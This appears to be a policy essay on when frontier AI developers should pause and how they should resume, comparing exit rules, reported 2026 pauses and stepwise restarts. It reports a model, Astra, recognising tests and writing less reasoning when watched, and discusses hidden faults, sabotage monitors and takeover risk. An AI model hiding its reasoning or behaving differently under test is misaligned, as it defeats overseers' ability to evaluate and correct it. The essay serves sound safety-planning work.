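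*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) bases its plans on how much time politics will allow. With strong international cooperation (Plan A), there might be ten years for safety work. If only the American government is committed (Plan B), it might secure one to three years. A leading company acting alone (Plan C) would have a lead of two to nine months to use for safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has little support and limited computing power for safety work. Someone can therefore think ten years would be best and still prepare for a delay of three months.

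### Before, during or after the automation of research

A developer that can slow down only briefly has to choose when to do it. Suppose it can stop for six months, the initial risk is 20 per cent, and safety research at today's speed has a *T* of two years. If it stops now, the risk falls to 15.6 per cent. If it waits until AI makes safety research five times as fast, a six-month stop reduces the risk to 5.7 per cent.

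*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* sets out a strategy for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company would keep advancing its models until they were capable enough, though perhaps not yet trustworthy enough, to automate both AI research and the continuing safety work. It would then stop increasing their general abilities and use most of its lead to align them and improve their safety research. After that, it would hand them the management of further development, keeping some of its lead so that they could also proceed carefully.

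The roadmap gives several reasons to slow down earlier:

- The company may be unable to contain its models before they reach that level.
- It may have a large enough lead to stop more than once.
- Chinese developers may depend mainly on stolen American models and methods. An early American slowdown would then slow them too, and would cost almost none of the lead.

Waiting until after research is automated would give the company more capable assistants. But people would have to understand the assistants' work before relying on it, and the roadmap predicts that human understanding will be the bottleneck by then. Going further would make sense mainly if the company had a reliable way to control more capable models or stop them from secretly working against it.

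A late slowdown also depends on a promise that the company may not keep. In the six-month example, even ignoring any danger on the way, stopping later is better only if the company is at least 31 per cent likely to stop. The roadmap predicts that companies will go too far before they slow down. It also calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" even if a company follows the plan, because a few months is so little time.

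Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon and seems pointless, people may refuse to support a later one that would be more useful. But governments need time to negotiate and set up inspections before research is automated. *AI 2040* therefore begins with a temporary halt to new training runs, during which governments negotiate the rules for a slower pace.

A late pause is hardest to arrange when the leading projects are equally advanced, because none has a lead to use up during a pause. For that case, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period just before dangerous systems arrive, and let inspectors verify that their biggest data centres are idle.

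## When to resume after a pause

An exit rule sets the conditions for resuming work after a pause and specifies who decides whether they have been met. Without one, whether work resumes depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. A company's voluntary pause ends as soon as its managers stop insisting on it, and they have more reason to stop each week, because chips stand idle, competitors catch up and nobody can show that one more week would make a difference. A legal ban, however, stays in force until somebody repeals it, and its defenders can always point to a danger that nobody has ruled out.

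The ban on commercial whaling shows how long a temporary measure can last. The International Whaling Commission voted for it in 1982 and promised to consider new catch limits by 1990. In 1994 its members accepted a method for calculating safe catches, but they have never used it to set a commercial limit. Lifting the ban takes a three-quarters majority, and many members oppose whaling however large the stocks are.

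### Four kinds of exit rule

The simplest rule for ending a pause is a fixed time limit. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would end on a known date unless a qualified agency extended it. This rule requires no measurement, but the pause can end before researchers have learned anything about the model.

A pause tied to a technical milestone ends when researchers can do something they could not do before. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing its first capability threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Pachocki's example, in his essay for OpenAI, is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects AI to help with research on monitoring, but probably not quickly enough to let pretraining accelerate as much as it otherwise could.

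Under a third kind of rule, the developer has to persuade a reviewer with a safety case. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about whether to develop a system at all. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for training, because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

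The Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety covered the statement in its newsletter. The wording makes both conditions necessary but does not oblige anyone to lift the prohibition once they are met.

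Some proposals include a permanent ban. The Sanders and Casar bill would end its general halt once a new department had staff and safety rules, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the bill's ban on superintelligence as permanent.

### One system under all four rules

Suppose a developer has paused before using a new model to build its successor. The model has behaved well in every test, but the developer can explain only some of what happens inside it. The developer's nearest competitor is three months behind.

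| Exit rule | May work resume? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Yes, when the time is up, unless the agency extends it | The agency, if it chooses to act |
| Successor to today's monitors | Not yet | Whoever certifies the milestone, which Pachocki leaves open |
| Accepted safety case | Perhaps for restricted work | The reviewer |
| Scientific consensus and public buy-in | No, if the successor would be superintelligent | The statement does not specify anyone |

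The agency would find it hard to justify an extension because it has no bad test result to cite. Developers only partly understand any of their models, so citing that as the reason would justify extending every wait. The developer keeps its lead if the competitor has to wait just as long after finishing its own model. Otherwise, a 60-day wait cuts the developer's lead to about a month, and a 90-day wait eliminates it.

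The milestone depends on better monitoring, so the model's good behaviour does not count towards it. The developer's partial understanding would count only if researchers could turn it into a working monitor.

A safety case could allow some of the work to resume. The developer might argue that the model is trustworthy, which is hard to show when nobody fully understands it. The developer could instead argue that the model could not do serious harm even if it were untrustworthy, because it would work in a sealed cluster and people would approve each experiment. A reviewer might accept that argument for a few projects but reject it for unrestricted research.

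Much depends on who reviews the case. Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers would review it, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If three managers each had an independent 50% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe run, all three would approve it one time in eight. But they work for the same company and read the same evidence, so they would often make the same errors.

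Outside reviewers are more independent but may have no veto. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that the researchers who tested Astra told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

The social test would most clearly bar the developer from continuing, but its prohibition would apply only if the successor counted as superintelligent. Somebody would have to make that judgement before the successor existed.

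### What developers had published before the 2026 pauses

Before its pauses in August and September 2026, OpenAI had published one general criterion, in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of developing a model at the Critical level, and let the company's leaders decide what was sufficient. The more detailed guidelines on safety cases appeared on 28 September, eight days after the incident that led to the September pause and three days before training resumed.

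Anthropic announced a criterion for ending its pretraining delay only after the delay had begun. The Straits Times reports that the test is whether the company is satisfied with its progress by January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date, and that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. The end of the company's 14-day wait is easier to determine, because anyone who knows when a model finished training can calculate it.

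### Evidence that only the next system can provide

A halt on all training could prevent a developer from gathering the safety evidence it needs to resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. A complete halt would have ruled out those smaller runs too. But their results are useful only if the large model resembles the small ones, and any new abilities it has may bring new faults.

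More testing of the existing model may not help either. Suppose researchers think there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has a serious hidden fault. If a faulty model would behave well in 90 per cent of tests, 20 tests without a problem would reduce that chance to about 3 per cent. But if a faulty model would detect every test and behave well in response, the chance would still be 20 per cent after 20,000 tests.

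Rodriguez reports that Astra, which recognised tests about half the time, also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A milestone based on reading a model's reasoning could therefore become harder to reach if developers kept training more capable models during the pause.

OpenAI suggests that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and block further training when the rate passes a set threshold, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A threshold of 10 per cent would have blocked further training of Astra. But a developer could also lower the measured rate without making the model safer, by training it not to mention its suspicions. To discourage models from hiding their reasoning, OpenAI would prevent the automated graders used in training from seeing it.

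### Pressure to weaken a milestone

Developers may be tempted to relax an exit rule when they are close to meeting it. Suppose the rule requires a monitor that catches 99 per cent of planted sabotage attempts, and after ten weeks the best monitor catches 95 per cent. That monitor misses five times as many attempts as the rule allows. With a competitor about two weeks from catching up, managers could lower the threshold, choose easier tests or decide that 95 per cent is good enough.

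Competitors do not always wait when one developer pauses. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run. OpenAI's framework already lets the company relax its safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

Some revisions to an exit rule are reasonable, because a milestone may turn out to measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved the risks of AI persuasion out of the framework and left them to other company policies. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company makes such a change because it learned something or because the old rule was inconvenient. As a safeguard, developers could be allowed to tighten an exit rule at any time but need an outside reviewer's consent to loosen it during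 a pause.

The reviewer would also need access to the measurements. InfoCom notes that OpenAI calculates its published perplexity scores on its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. If a shared limit used such scores, other developers would have to trust OpenAI's account of when it had reached the limit.

### Consensus that may never arrive

The Superintelligence Statement does not define "broad" consensus or "strong" buy-in. If consensus means near-unanimity, a few dissenting scientists could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely. If it means a majority vote at one conference, the organisers could influence the result by choosing whom to invite.

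Polling gives little guidance on what would count as buy-in. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi cites the organisers' finding that 64 per cent of people agreed with the statement, while 5 per cent supported the status quo. This suggests wide support for a prohibition, but it does not show what would persuade those people to lift one. Scientists and the public might also change their minds at different times. Patients hoping for cures might want to proceed before scientists were confident, or scientists might be satisfied while most people still feared for their jobs.

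Supporters can reply that nobody should build superintelligence if the public never agrees to it. That position is consistent, and OpenAI has accepted part of it by writing that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But a prohibition that might last forever needs a stronger justification than a temporary one. Supporters would also have to name a body that could lift the prohibition, such as a national legislature or the members of a treaty. Otherwise, the dispute over whether the conditions had been met might never end.

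### Restarting in reversible steps

Letting every developer resume on the same date can set off a rush, because each has a reason to prepare its code, data and chips in advance and start its largest run that day. Evaluators would then have to review all the new models at once. If six developers each needed a month-long review and there was only one qualified team, the last developer would have to wait six months for its review to finish or accept a hurried one.

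The incentives a milestone creates depend on whether one developer's success lets the others resume. If it does, each developer may leave the expensive monitoring research to its competitors. If every developer has to build its own monitor, the first to succeed has a reason to keep the method secret, although sharing it would make the others safer.

Biologists faced a similar problem with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. American guidelines followed in 1976, and officials later relaxed them as evidence, some of it from experiments under tight containment, suggested that the dangers were smaller than researchers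 had feared. However, AI developers have much more money at stake, and AI systems, unlike bacteria, may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

OpenAI also restarted in steps during the summer of 2026. It restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments. Its November policy, described in OpenAI's account of managing frontier risk, divides a model's later progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each advance. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access during the research stage.

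For the imagined model, a stepwise restart might look like this:

| What may resume | Evidence needed for the next step | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs with no internet access | Faults are no worse than researchers predicted | Delete the small models |
| Safety research by the new model in a sealed cluster | Monitors catch planted sabotage | Stop the work and discard its results |
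| One full-size training run, with regular checks | No serious new faults appear | Return to an earlier saved copy |
| Capability research by the new model | Outside reviewers find no reason to stop | Stop the work, though people will remember its discoveries |

If the developer needed a three-week review before each of the last three steps, the reviews would take nine weeks, or about two-thirds of its three-month lead. One-week reviews would use less than a quarter of the lead, but the reviewers might miss more problems.

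IT之家 reports that OpenAI's "Control Room" can cut off further model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Under the company's September guidelines, a run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

Undoing a faulty model's effects takes longer than stopping it, because the model may already have written training data for other models or scored their answers. OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every such use so that they can remove the model's influence. Even with good records, nobody can make people forget a better training method or reliably recall weights that have been published or stolen. A restart plan should leave steps with permanent effects until last and require the strongest evidence for them.
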